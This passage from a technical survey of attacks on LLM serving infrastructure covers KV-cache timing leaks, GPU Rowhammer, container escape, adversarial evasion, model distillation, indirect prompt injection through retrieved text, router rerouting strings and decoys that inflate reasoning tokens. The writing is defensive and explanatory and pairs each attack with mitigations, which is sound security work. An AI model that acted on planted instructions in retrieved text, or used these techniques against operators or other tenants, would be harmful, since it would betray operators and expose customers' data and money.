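All the attacks so far depend on access or input that the software should have refused, but Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for failures that an ordinary customer could cause with valid requests. They used **fuzzing**, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers alter one input at a time. The team's tool, GRIEF, alters a whole schedule of requests,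 because a serving engine handles many at once and shares memory among them.

GRIEF works in three steps:

1. It generates a timetable that specifies when each simulated customer sends, cancels or abandons a request, and runs it on a live serving engine.
2. It watches response times, errors, memory use and the KV cache. It keeps the timetables that cause unusual behaviour, then changes their timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two timetables together.
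3. It replays suspicious cases under controlled conditions, to separate real flaws from chance.

The last step is necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt without any flaw. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them. GRIEF therefore finds the first token at which the original answer and the replay differ, and calculates

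Δ = log *P*(replayed token) − log *P*(original token)

where both probabilities come from the replay. If the original token is among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a small threshold, GRIEF dismisses the difference as harmless.

Suppose the lender's assistant first said a customer's money would arrive on "Monday", but said "Friday" in the replay. If the probabilities in the replay were 0.50 for Friday and 0.48 for Monday, Δ is about 0.04 (using natural logarithms), which is close to a tie. If they were 0.90 for Friday and 0.001 for Monday, Δ is about 6.8. A model working normally would rarely have chosen Monday in that case, so something in the serving engine probably interfered with the first answer.

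Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of two engines, vLLM and SGLang, with a small language model. They count 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type covers only 13:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted memory or poor isolation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 |
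| Crash or loss of service | 2 | 1 |

The first type can produce wrong answers. To test one of these flaws, the researchers gave a larger model arithmetic problems with known solutions, alongside either an ordinary request or one that triggered the flaw. One problem asked for the total of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. When the problem ran alone, the model answered 87. When it ran alongside the trigger, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

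However, an attacker could not choose what the wrong answer would be. The researchers tried three unrelated trigger prompts, and all three produced identical corrupted output for each affected problem. The trigger disturbed the stored state that the engine was reusing, and its wording made no difference. At the lender, an attacker might be able to make the assistant give someone a wrong payment date, but could not choose the date.

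One experiment measured the slowdown for eight ordinary clients on vLLM. Normally, their median wait for a first token was about 12 milliseconds. An attacking client then sent valid requests of a particular kind, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During the attack, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The attacker's requests created extra work for a central loop that drives the engine for all clients, and the operating system kept suspending the loop. Service returned to normal when the attack stopped.

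GRIEF found the crash in SGLang, which can serve one model with several LoRA adapters, small add-ons that specialise it for different uses. A combination of 53 events crashed a new server in about ten seconds, although the server could handle each source of pressure on its own. The requests before the crash looked normal in the log, so an engineer would have struggled to find the cause there.

All three demonstrations used a single GPU, so these failures come from sharing an engine, not from distributing it. The researchers tested only servers they controlled, and severity elsewhere would depend on how an operator separates tenants and limits their requests.

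Reused state can also cause errors by accident. According to vuln.today, until version 0.4.6 LMCache shortened the identifiers of images and similar inputs to one of 65,536 values. If the values are evenly spread, there is a 50% chance that two of about 300 different images share an identifier. The engine may then use stored results for the wrong image. The flaw's official severity is only 1.1, but that score is for an attack by someone who already has local access, not for accidental collisions.

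### What intruders took

In actual attacks, intruders have mainly taken credentials and computing time. Microsoft saw both credential harvesting and cryptomining in the attacks on AI systems that it reported, as Oligo did in the ShadowRay campaigns. The NadMesh botnet also steals credentials. In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, confirmed a breach of its Console, a service teams use to share access to models. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), said the intruders reached an old system behind a hosted key proxy and exposed the provider keys that users had stored there.

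The evidence for other losses is weaker because it shows only what the flaws made possible. The Ollama flaw could have revealed private conversations, and Oligo warned that an intruder in a serving engine could steal models. Stolen keys and computing time are also easier to turn into money, since an intruder can immediately use a provider account or mine cryptocurrency.

We have no evidence that an intruder changed a model's answers in any of these break-ins. Zhao and colleagues changed them only on their own servers. An intruder who can run code in one of the lender's scoring replicas could presumably replace the model file or change a score from 0.13 to 0.07 before it reaches the decision service. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a few altered loan scores would look like ordinary model errors, whereas a cryptominer shows up in a GPU's workload.

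## Leaks and interference between customers on shared hardware

Providers put many customers on the same hardware, which is called multi-tenancy. This sometimes lets one customer learn what others are doing, or disturb their work, without breaking into anything. Most of these problems would exist even if the provider had only one machine, because they come from multi-tenancy rather than distribution.

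### What sharing saves

GPUs are expensive, and a small customer rarely keeps one busy. To sell the idle time, providers can let several customers' programs take turns on the same GPU, which is called **time-slicing**.

Serving engines also process requests from different customers together in a **batch**. To produce a token, a GPU must read the model's weights (numbers learned in training) from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. Larger batches produce more tokens per second overall, though each customer may wait longer.

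Sharing KV caches saves memory as well as computation. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of a KV cache at roughly 1 MB per token. If 50 customers send prompts that open with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, separate copies would need about 100 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold, while one shared copy would need about 2 GB. *KVShare* (2025) reports that its system for sharing caches between customers cut the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 9.39 and raised throughput by 20 per cent.

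### What response times reveal

A serving engine such as vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of *B* tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule:

*h*₀ = *H*(block 0), and *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*) for each later block

Every label depends on all the text before it, so the engine can reuse a block only if two prompts match from the first token. If *B* is 16 and two prompts share their first 100 tokens, the engine reuses six blocks, or 96 tokens. The labels don't identify the sender, so one tenant's prompt can speed up another's, and a fast answer suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

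Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for this in September and October 2024, using ordinary customer accounts. One account played the victim and sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and timed the first token of the answer. For comparison, the researchers timed fresh random prompts that could not have been in any cache. They collected 250 times of each kind and calculated

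*D* = the largest value, over all times *t*, of *F*(hit, *t*) − *F*(miss, *t*)

where *F* is the share of answers that arrived within *t* seconds. If 80 per cent of the possible cache hits arrived within 0.3 seconds but only 10 per cent of the fresh prompts did, *D* would be at least 0.7. The researchers reported caching only when a gap as large as the one they saw had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without it.

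The researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation. The audit is therefore a poor guide to which providers share caches today, but it showed that the leak existed in commercial services.

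The leak was also narrow, because an attacker could only check whether somebody had sent a prompt with an opening the attacker had guessed. With short prompts, detection was no better than chance. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time and failed, partly because they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. The system also cached each guess, so a later fast answer might result only from the attacker's own earlier request.

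Wu and colleagues reconstructed prompts on their own server, which ran Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used the order in which answers arrived instead of their speed. SGLang's scheduler gave priority to the waiting request that shared the longest opening with cached text, so a correct guess moved ahead of wrong ones. The attacker needed a normal customer's access, the model's public list of tokens and knowledge of how the scheduler worked.

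The reported success rate, which counts partial recoveries, was 95 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt and 99 per cent when the attacker knew its template. In the hardest of three test collections, an attacker without background knowledge recovered 56 of 180 prompts in full and 102 in part. Knowing the template raised the number of full recoveries to 170. In one case, an attacker who knew a health template needed 60 requests to find the gender, age, weight and height that a user had typed into it. The lender's assistant would also be a promising target, because every customer's question follows the same instructions.

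The attack weakened when more than 200 people used the server at once, because their requests pushed the victim's text out of the cache. Wu and colleagues did not try it on a public cloud, where distribution helps the victim because an attacker's guess may reach a different GPU from the one that holds the victim's cache. In the 2024 audit, the shared caches for OpenAI's and Azure's embedding model showed up only after the victim had sent each prompt 25 times, perhaps because requests were landing on several servers with separate caches. However, an inference gateway that sends each request to the replica that has already cached its opening text would remove much of this protection.

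### Separate caches and hidden hits

A provider can stop tenants from sharing cached text by adding a secret value for each tenant, called a salt, to the first hash, so that *h*₀ = *H*(salt, block 0). Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the salt changes them all, and the hashes of two tenants with identical prompts never match.

Researchers disagree about how much of caching's benefit is lost when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the benefit, because strangers seldom send prompts with long identical openings. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that ending sharing between users removes most of the benefit. Both can be right, depending on the service. Strangers writing their own prompts have little to share, but users of one application may all send the same long instructions.

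Systems that share selectively try to keep common instructions in a shared cache and private text in separate ones. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of methods that isolate caches more strictly. The protection depends on recognising private text, so if the software misses an account number, it goes into the shared cache.

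Isolating tenants from each other may also fail to protect a single tenant's customers from one another. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) points out that the isolation from salting "ends at the account". When the lender's gateway sends overflow questions to an outside provider, it uses the lender's account for all its customers. The provider treats them as one tenant, so it might reuse work from one borrower's question to speed up another's. Promptfoo's *side channel*, a catalogue of published attacks, summarises a study that observed such reuse between customers in five gateway configurations, all of which deliberately pooled customers' access.

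A provider could instead keep the shared cache and delay answers from cache hits so that they look as slow as misses. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save GPU time. Hiding a hit completely is difficult, though, because the skipped work can be detectable in other ways. *Where the Savings Go* describes a way to read the cache by counting steps, which queueing delays do not affect. It works only if no other tenant's request arrives in the short window around the probe.

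### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row can make charge leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, **Rowhammer**, allows a program to change data it has no permission to access. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced it on a separate NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory.

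They found only eight bits that they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested, but one can be enough to ruin a model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, as a sign, a five-bit exponent *E* and a ten-bit fraction *M*. For ordinary values, the size of the weight is

2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *M*/1024)

If the top bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, *E* rises by 16 and the weight is multiplied by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, which can outweigh everything else the model computes.

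The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models. They tried each flip up to 50 times, on a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. Accuracy for one model, ResNet50, fell from 80 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Two other flips, in the fraction instead of the exponent, made almost no difference. The experiment made the models useless but did not steer them towards a chosen answer.

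The attacker had to run code on the same time-sliced GPU as the victim, where both programs' data could stay in memory between turns. The attack also relied on a memory manager that immediately gave freed space to the next program, which let the attacker place the victim's weights in memory prone to bit flips. The researchers carried out the attack only in their own tests. They found no bit flips on an A100, a server GPU with a different kind of memory, or on an RTX 3080.

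In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. If three flip, the GPU may "correct" the data to a wrong value without detecting the error. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that ECC used 6.5 per cent of memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* noted that nobody was exploiting the flaw at the time.

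Three further attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used flipped bits to take control of the computer that hosts the GPU. ECC still stopped all of them. In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, defeated it by hammering the rows next to their target far more intensely than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in defence. The number of flips on the A6000 with ECC off shows how much stronger the attack had become:

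| Attack | Bit flips per GB |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same group. On an A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one error an hour that ECC could not correct, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the host. Preparation took four days, but the final stage gained unrestricted access to memory in less than two minutes.

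The GPUThor paper demonstrates this takeover with ECC enabled on only one GPU model, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that it worked on all four models in the study. The researchers rented the other three models from a cloud provider that gave them no option to enable ECC, so the provider's customers could not have followed NVIDIA's advice to enable it.

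The attack has no CVE number, according to OSG (2026), a security bulletin for research computing sites. NVIDIA's notice of 21 August 2026 recommends using ECC together with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. It also recommends monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. The IOMMU helps considerably. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found 26 usable double-bit errors and one usable triple-bit error. Their takeover through double-bit errors worked only with the IOMMU off, while the triple-bit error worked either way.

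A complete fix needs new hardware, according to The Next Web. The immediate danger to large AI data centres is less clear, because GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM GPUs tested, and most of NVIDIA's data-centre models use HBM memory. The researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026.

### Escape from a GPU container

To let a container use a GPU, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs a program on the host machine with full privileges while the container starts. In July 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz disclosed that this program accepted certain settings from the container's image. A malicious image could use those settings to run the attacker's code on the host, with full control of it. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

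The attacker had to get a vulnerable host to run an image they had chosen. That would be hard at the lender, where employees decide what runs, but some AI clouds let any paying customer supply an image. An attacker who escaped on one of those clouds could read or alter the models and data of every other tenant on the machine, whether or not they shared a GPU. Wiz demonstrated the escape but did not report any attacks using it.

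This flaw was probably easier to exploit than the timing leaks or the bit flips, since it required no guessing and no particular memory chip. It was also much easier to repair, because operators only had to install an update. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine limits the damage from future flaws of this kind, because an attacker who escapes from a container must still escape from the virtual machine.

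### Competition for experts in a batch

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to one or a few of its experts. Some designs limit how many tokens each expert can take per batch, so customers whose tokens share a batch compete for places. Suppose a batch contains four tokens and two experts can take two each. If an attacker's two tokens come first and fill expert A, a customer's token that would normally go to A has to go to B, which may change the answer the customer gets.

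Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024), as a proof of concept on a toy system. The attacker only had to submit requests that landed in the same batch as the victim's. The attack caused no error when the model filled places in order and the victim's request came first. Coming first protects the victim less in models that send each token to several experts.

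A follow-up, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), used the same competition to read another user's prompt. The attacker arranged the batch so that a correct guess at the victim's next token would change the attacker's own output. The attack required a local copy of the model and close control over the rest of the batch, which an ordinary customer of a busy service would struggle to get.

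The remedy is to give every expert enough room for the whole batch or to keep tenants in separate batches, though either can waste capacity. The corrupted answers that Zhao and colleagues produced are a more pressing reason to keep sensitive requests apart, because they came from flaws in widely used software.

### Dedicated machines and confidential computing

If a tenant has a whole GPU to itself, no other tenant can flip bits in its memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature separates tenants more cheaply by giving each one its own memory channels on a shared GPU. Lin and colleagues reasoned that this would block GPUHammer's attack on another tenant's data, but left testing to future work.

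Renting a dedicated GPU does not protect a company from programs it runs itself. GPUThor can start from an unprivileged program on an unshared GPU, and The Next Web points out that AI teams routinely run downloaded models and packages. Dedicated machines also cost more, and the lender's own customers would still share one serving engine and its cache.

**Confidential computing** is designed to stop the provider, or someone who has taken over its software, from reading a tenant's data. The processor encrypts the tenant's memory and blocks the provider's software from accessing it. It also signs a statement of which software is running, called an attestation, which the tenant can check before sending any data. NVIDIA's version assigns one or more entire GPUs to a single protected virtual machine, so it also keeps other tenants out of those GPUs' memory.

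In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on this protection. Battering RAM defeated protections from Intel and AMD with a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap recorded traffic to an Intel server's memory and recovered the key that signs attestations. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to the newer DDR5 with equipment costing less than $1,000. It also showed that stolen keys could undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation depends partly on the main processor's protection. A tenant could then receive a valid-looking attestation from a machine that was not protecting the tenant's data.

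WireTap and TEE.fail worked because the processor always encrypted the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer could recognise repeated values. All three attacks were laboratory demonstrations that required someone to open the server and attach equipment. Another customer renting time over the internet could not do this, but a dishonest employee of the provider might. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from the protection they promise. Confidential computing therefore makes it harder for a provider to spy on its customers, but they must still trust the provider.

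A protected virtual machine does not prevent cache-timing leaks between customers who share a serving engine inside it. The engine still answers cached prompts faster, and customers can measure the difference from outside the machine.

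## Adversarial inputs and model extraction

Timing leaks and bit flips exploit the systems that run a model, but an attacker can also exploit what the model has learned, using the same interface as ordinary customers. An **adversarial input** is an input built to make a model give an output the model's operator does not want. **Model extraction** means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Software updates rarely stop either attack, because the software may be working as its developers intended.

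### Attacks on training and attacks on use

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, sorts attacks by when they happen. Training-time attacks, known as poisoning, tamper with the data, code or parameters that produce a model. Deployment-time attacks work through the inputs sent to the finished model, without changing the model itself. They include evasion, which alters an input to change the model's output; attacks that waste computation; and privacy attacks, which reveal the training data or the model.

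The catalogue also sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. At the lender, an applicant is a black-box attacker, but someone who copies the scoring model's file from the model registry gains white-box knowledge. An ordinary break-in can therefore make a later evasion attack much easier.

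### How small changes add up

Let *x* be the list of features that describes an input, and *f*(*x*) the model's output. In one common definition, evasion means finding a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every feature *i*

so no single feature changes by more than *e*. If the input is a photograph and *e* is small, a person sees the same picture before and after. Other definitions limit the overall size of the change, or the number of features that the attacker touches.

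A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Its score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The change *d* moves the score by *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises each feature with a positive weight by *e* and lowers each feature with a negative weight by *e*. Every term is then positive, and the total shift is *e* × (|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|). With 1,000 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and *e* = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1.0, although each feature contributes an average of only 0.001.

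Random errors of the same size shift the model's output far less because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and each of 1,000 features moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy data and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change.

Suppose the lender's scoring model is linear in the log-odds of default, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). An applicant with a 0.13 chance of default has log-odds of about −1.90. Lowering that by 1.0 gives −2.90, a probability of about 0.05, and the lender approves the loan because its cut-off is 0.10. But the applicant cannot alter most of the features, because data such as her missed payments come from the feature store. If she controls only 20 of the 1,000 features, with weights of average size, she can shift the score by 0.02, which lowers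 the probability from 0.13 to 0.128. Lying about her income would work better, but that is ordinary fraud and requires no mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar limit in network security, where methods developed for images often produce inputs that could not exist.

Neural networks behave almost linearly over a small enough range of inputs, so the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as each feature changes, can take the place of a linear model's weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves every feature by *e* in the direction that increases the error. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), usually the stronger attack, takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping every feature within *e* of its original value.

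### Attackers who see only the answers

An outsider cannot see the model's gradient but can estimate it. If the model returns a score, the attacker changes the input slightly and measures how the score changes. For a linear model that returns exact scores, 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate all 1,000 weights and the constant, which also extracts the model. If the model returns only a decision, such as "approved" or "rejected", the attacker can search for where the decision changes and explore the boundary from there. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

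Some attackers need few queries to the target model because they train a substitute and build adversarial inputs against that instead, with full knowledge of its parameters. They then send those inputs to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

The lender gives applicants only a decision, and each application needs a name and a credit history, so even a few hundred trials would be difficult. If the lender also sold scores to loan brokers through a public interface, a dishonest broker could run those trials in an afternoon.

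### What replicas do to a query limit

The lender runs 12 replicas of its scoring model. Suppose each replica allows an account 100 requests an hour but counts only the requests it receives itself. An account whose requests spread evenly over the replicas can then send 1,200 an hour. In general,

queries per hour = accounts × replicas × limit per replica

An attacker with a larger budget can spread queries across more accounts, which makes the attack harder to detect. Each replica receives only about 83 of 1,000 attacking queries, and if the attacker divides them among ten accounts, each replica gets about eight from each account, too few to look odd in its log. The lender can stop the division among replicas from hiding the attack by counting requests at the gateway or in a shared store, but the attacker can still divide queries among accounts.

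Automatic scaling, in which the orchestrator starts more replicas when traffic rises, also makes it easier to send a flood of queries unnoticed. On a single server, the flood slows the service for everyone, so somebody notices. With automatic scaling, the service stays fast and the attacker gets every answer, so the operator may not notice the attack until the cloud bill arrives. If query limits apply per replica, each new replica also lets the attacker send more queries.

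Evasion attacks can also succeed against a model on a single machine. In a distributed system, an attacker can search for an adversarial input with less effort or less risk of detection if the operator leaves query counts and logs scattered across machines. An operator who collects them in one place may well see more than the owner of several unconnected servers would.

### Instructions in retrieved text

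In **prompt injection**, someone writes text that makes a language model act against its operator's wishes. For example, a customer typed such text directly into a car dealer's chatbot and got it to offer a Tahoe for one dollar. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the text into a document, web page or email and waits for an application to add it to a prompt, so the attacker never has to contact the model.

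An instruction hidden in a retrieved passage can work because the model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the passages as information only, but whether the model treats them that way depends on its training. Pickle files have a similar weakness because they mix data with commands, but engineers can replace pickle with a format that holds only data, while ordinary language has no equivalent.

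An attacker's gain depends on what the application is allowed to do. A planted passage that reaches the lender's assistant might make it give a customer false information about a payment, or change the customer's bank details if it has permission to do so. The lender can reduce the danger by controlling who may add documents to the vector database and by requiring human approval for anything that moves money. An assistant running on a single machine would need the same precautions, but connecting more services adds places where planted text can enter and actions the assistant can take.

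### The router between cheap and expensive models

Many applications use more than one language model, with a **router** that sends each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it well. The router scores each question for complexity and sends it to the expensive model if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator sets to control spending. The router is itself a small model, so an attacker can use evasion against it.

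In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) looked for short strings of tokens that raise a router's complexity score for any question they precede. Asking the router to treat a question as complex did not work well. The researchers instead started with a meaningless string and repeatedly replaced tokens, keeping the replacements that raised the score, which produced strings that look like gibberish. Against four open-source routers whose workings the researchers knew, the strings sent 88 to 100 per cent of test questions to the expensive model, up from 43 to 81 per cent without them.

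They then tried the same strings on commercial routers, without knowing how those worked, using 72 test questions:

| Router | Questions moved to a more expensive model | Cost of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 79 to 91% of those otherwise sent to the cheap model | Rose from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23 |
| OpenRouter | All of them with 9 of the 40 strings, none with the others | Rose from $0.03 to $0.25 with a successful string |
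| NotDiamond | 15 to 21% of those otherwise sent to the cheap model | Not measured |

NotDiamond looks more robust partly because it already sent 82 per cent of unaltered questions to the expensive model, which left less room for an attack to raise that share. The tests date from late 2024, and the companies may have changed their routers since.

An attacker might reroute questions to a more expensive model to run up a competitor's costs, or just to get better answers than they paid for. If an application charges two cents a question and the expensive model costs five, each rerouted question is worth three cents to the customer. The gibberish used to reroute questions did little harm to the answers. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44–50 per cent to 63–67 per cent because the stronger model answered more of them.

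A router can run on a single machine that holds two models. It matters more in cloud systems because outside providers charge for each request, so a wrong routing decision directly costs money.

### Inputs built to consume computation

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and providers usually hide these steps from the user but charge for them. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) shows how an outsider can make the model generate more of these hidden steps. The attacker places a decoy problem in a page that an application using the model is likely to retrieve. The model works on the decoy as well as the user's question, then gives a correct answer that doesn't mention the decoy.

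The attacker aims to alter the retrieved text so that the model generates many more reasoning tokens for the same question but gives about the same answer. An effective decoy problem does not have to be hard for people. In tests on three models, a Sudoku puzzle led to an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Kumar and colleagues report that the attack multiplied reasoning tokens by 13 on one set of factual questions and by 46 on another. In coding agents, which write and run programs, decoys hidden in project files multiplied the count by up to 17. If the lender's assistant normally uses 500 reasoning tokens per question, at $10 per million tokens, 10,000 questions a day cost $50. At 46 times the tokens, the daily bill is $2,300. Customers would notice at most a slower reply, and an application that is free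 or has a fixed price cannot pass the cost on to them.

A limit on queries per account does not stop this attack, because honest customers send the queries. The lender could also limit reasoning tokens per question, but a low limit would cut off difficult questions, and the lender might pay for reasoning that ends without an answer. Automatic scaling keeps the service running while the bill rises. If the lender has capped its capacity, customers wait instead. In both cases, the cause is the retrieved text and the price of computation, and a model on one rented GPU would do the same unnecessary computation.

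### Extraction across thousands of accounts

Recovering a large language model's exact parameters from its answers is far harder than solving for 1,000 weights, but a competitor may not need them. In **distillation**, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with another company's model without permission is extraction.

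In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation attacks on its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Over 30 days, 700 exchanges would be about 23 a day, fewer than many programmers make. But the exchanges were not spread evenly across accounts. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

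Resellers supplied much of the access. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The traffic went through third-party cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own interface. This distribution mattered because each platform could see only its own part of the traffic. Anthropic says it connected the accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repeated use of similar prompts. It now shares such signs with cloud providers and other AI companies.

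These accusations come from one company, Anthropic, which sells the model in question and argues for export controls on advanced chips, a policy its report supports. The three companies had not replied to Fox News when it published, and Fortune (2026) questioned where to draw the line between such copying and standard industry practice. Even if the counts are right, they do not measure how much the copying improved the other companies' models.

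In September, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that three US agencies had accused six China-based firms of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a weaker source because it summarizes a news report, puts one campaign attributed to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges. It also says that access was gained partly through stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys, which gives thieves another market for provider keys taken from gateways.

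Some copying involves more than asking ordinary questions in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into revealing their hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

For the lender, a copied scoring model would be worse than lost intellectual property. A fraudster with a close copy could privately test thousands of invented applications on it, without being restricted by the lender's query limit, and submit only the one that passed.

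### Defences and attackers who adapt

Researchers have proposed many defences against evasion, but other researchers have broken most of them. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team evaded 10 methods of detecting adversarial inputs and another defeated 13 published defences. The original tests had usually used existing attacks, whereas the later teams designed attacks for each defence. Research in 2025 found that attackers who adapted to each defence also defeated most of the published defences for language models.

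Shafran and colleagues added gibberish strings to questions to raise the score a router gave them. A simple filter for unnatural text caught 97 per cent of the altered questions for one router, while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of normal ones. When they searched for strings that raised the score but also looked statistically normal, the filter caught none of them in the same test. Watching for accounts that reach the expensive model unusually often might work better, but an attacker can open a new account before the pattern shows.

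A newer filter from *RerouteGuard* (2026) reportedly detected all the rerouting attacks in its developers' tests, with false alarms on fewer than 4 per cent of normal questions. That could still mean nearly 400 in every 10,000. Because the earlier filter failed, the new one needs testing by an independent team that knows how it works and tries to get past it.

Three defences have held up better than others against evasion attacks. Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Randomised smoothing has the model classify many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee for some inputs and some sizes of change. Formal verification proves that no change within a given limit can alter the output. Adversarial training and smoothing usually reduce accuracy on normal inputs, and formal verification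 requires a great deal of computation.

Defences against extraction look more promising in the short run, because a company can watch all its accounts and change its methods without announcing how. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on what the company calls early evidence, that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. A cut of that size would have left between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges reported in February, and the lower figure is about the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

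### An automatic defence in Kubeflow

Cloud-native tools could make a defence quicker to apply. Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, built a system in which Kubeflow, the Kubernetes toolkit for machine learning, retrains a model that seems to be under attack. They tested it on a model that recognises handwritten digits.

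The researchers assume the attacker is an insider who can start a container in the cluster and read the model file from shared storage. The insider uses FGSM to alter the digits. The program that serves the model compares the model's accuracy on incoming data with a stored baseline. If accuracy has fallen by more than 5 per cent, Kubeflow starts a job that retrains the model using adversarial training with PGD. The researchers then attacked the retrained model, first with digits altered to fool the old model and then with digits altered to fool the new one.

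| Largest change per pixel (*e*) | Old model under attack | New model, digits made for the old one | New model, digits made for the new one | New model, normal digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 94.56% | 92.42% | 99.18% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 92.86% | 88.57% | 98.96% |
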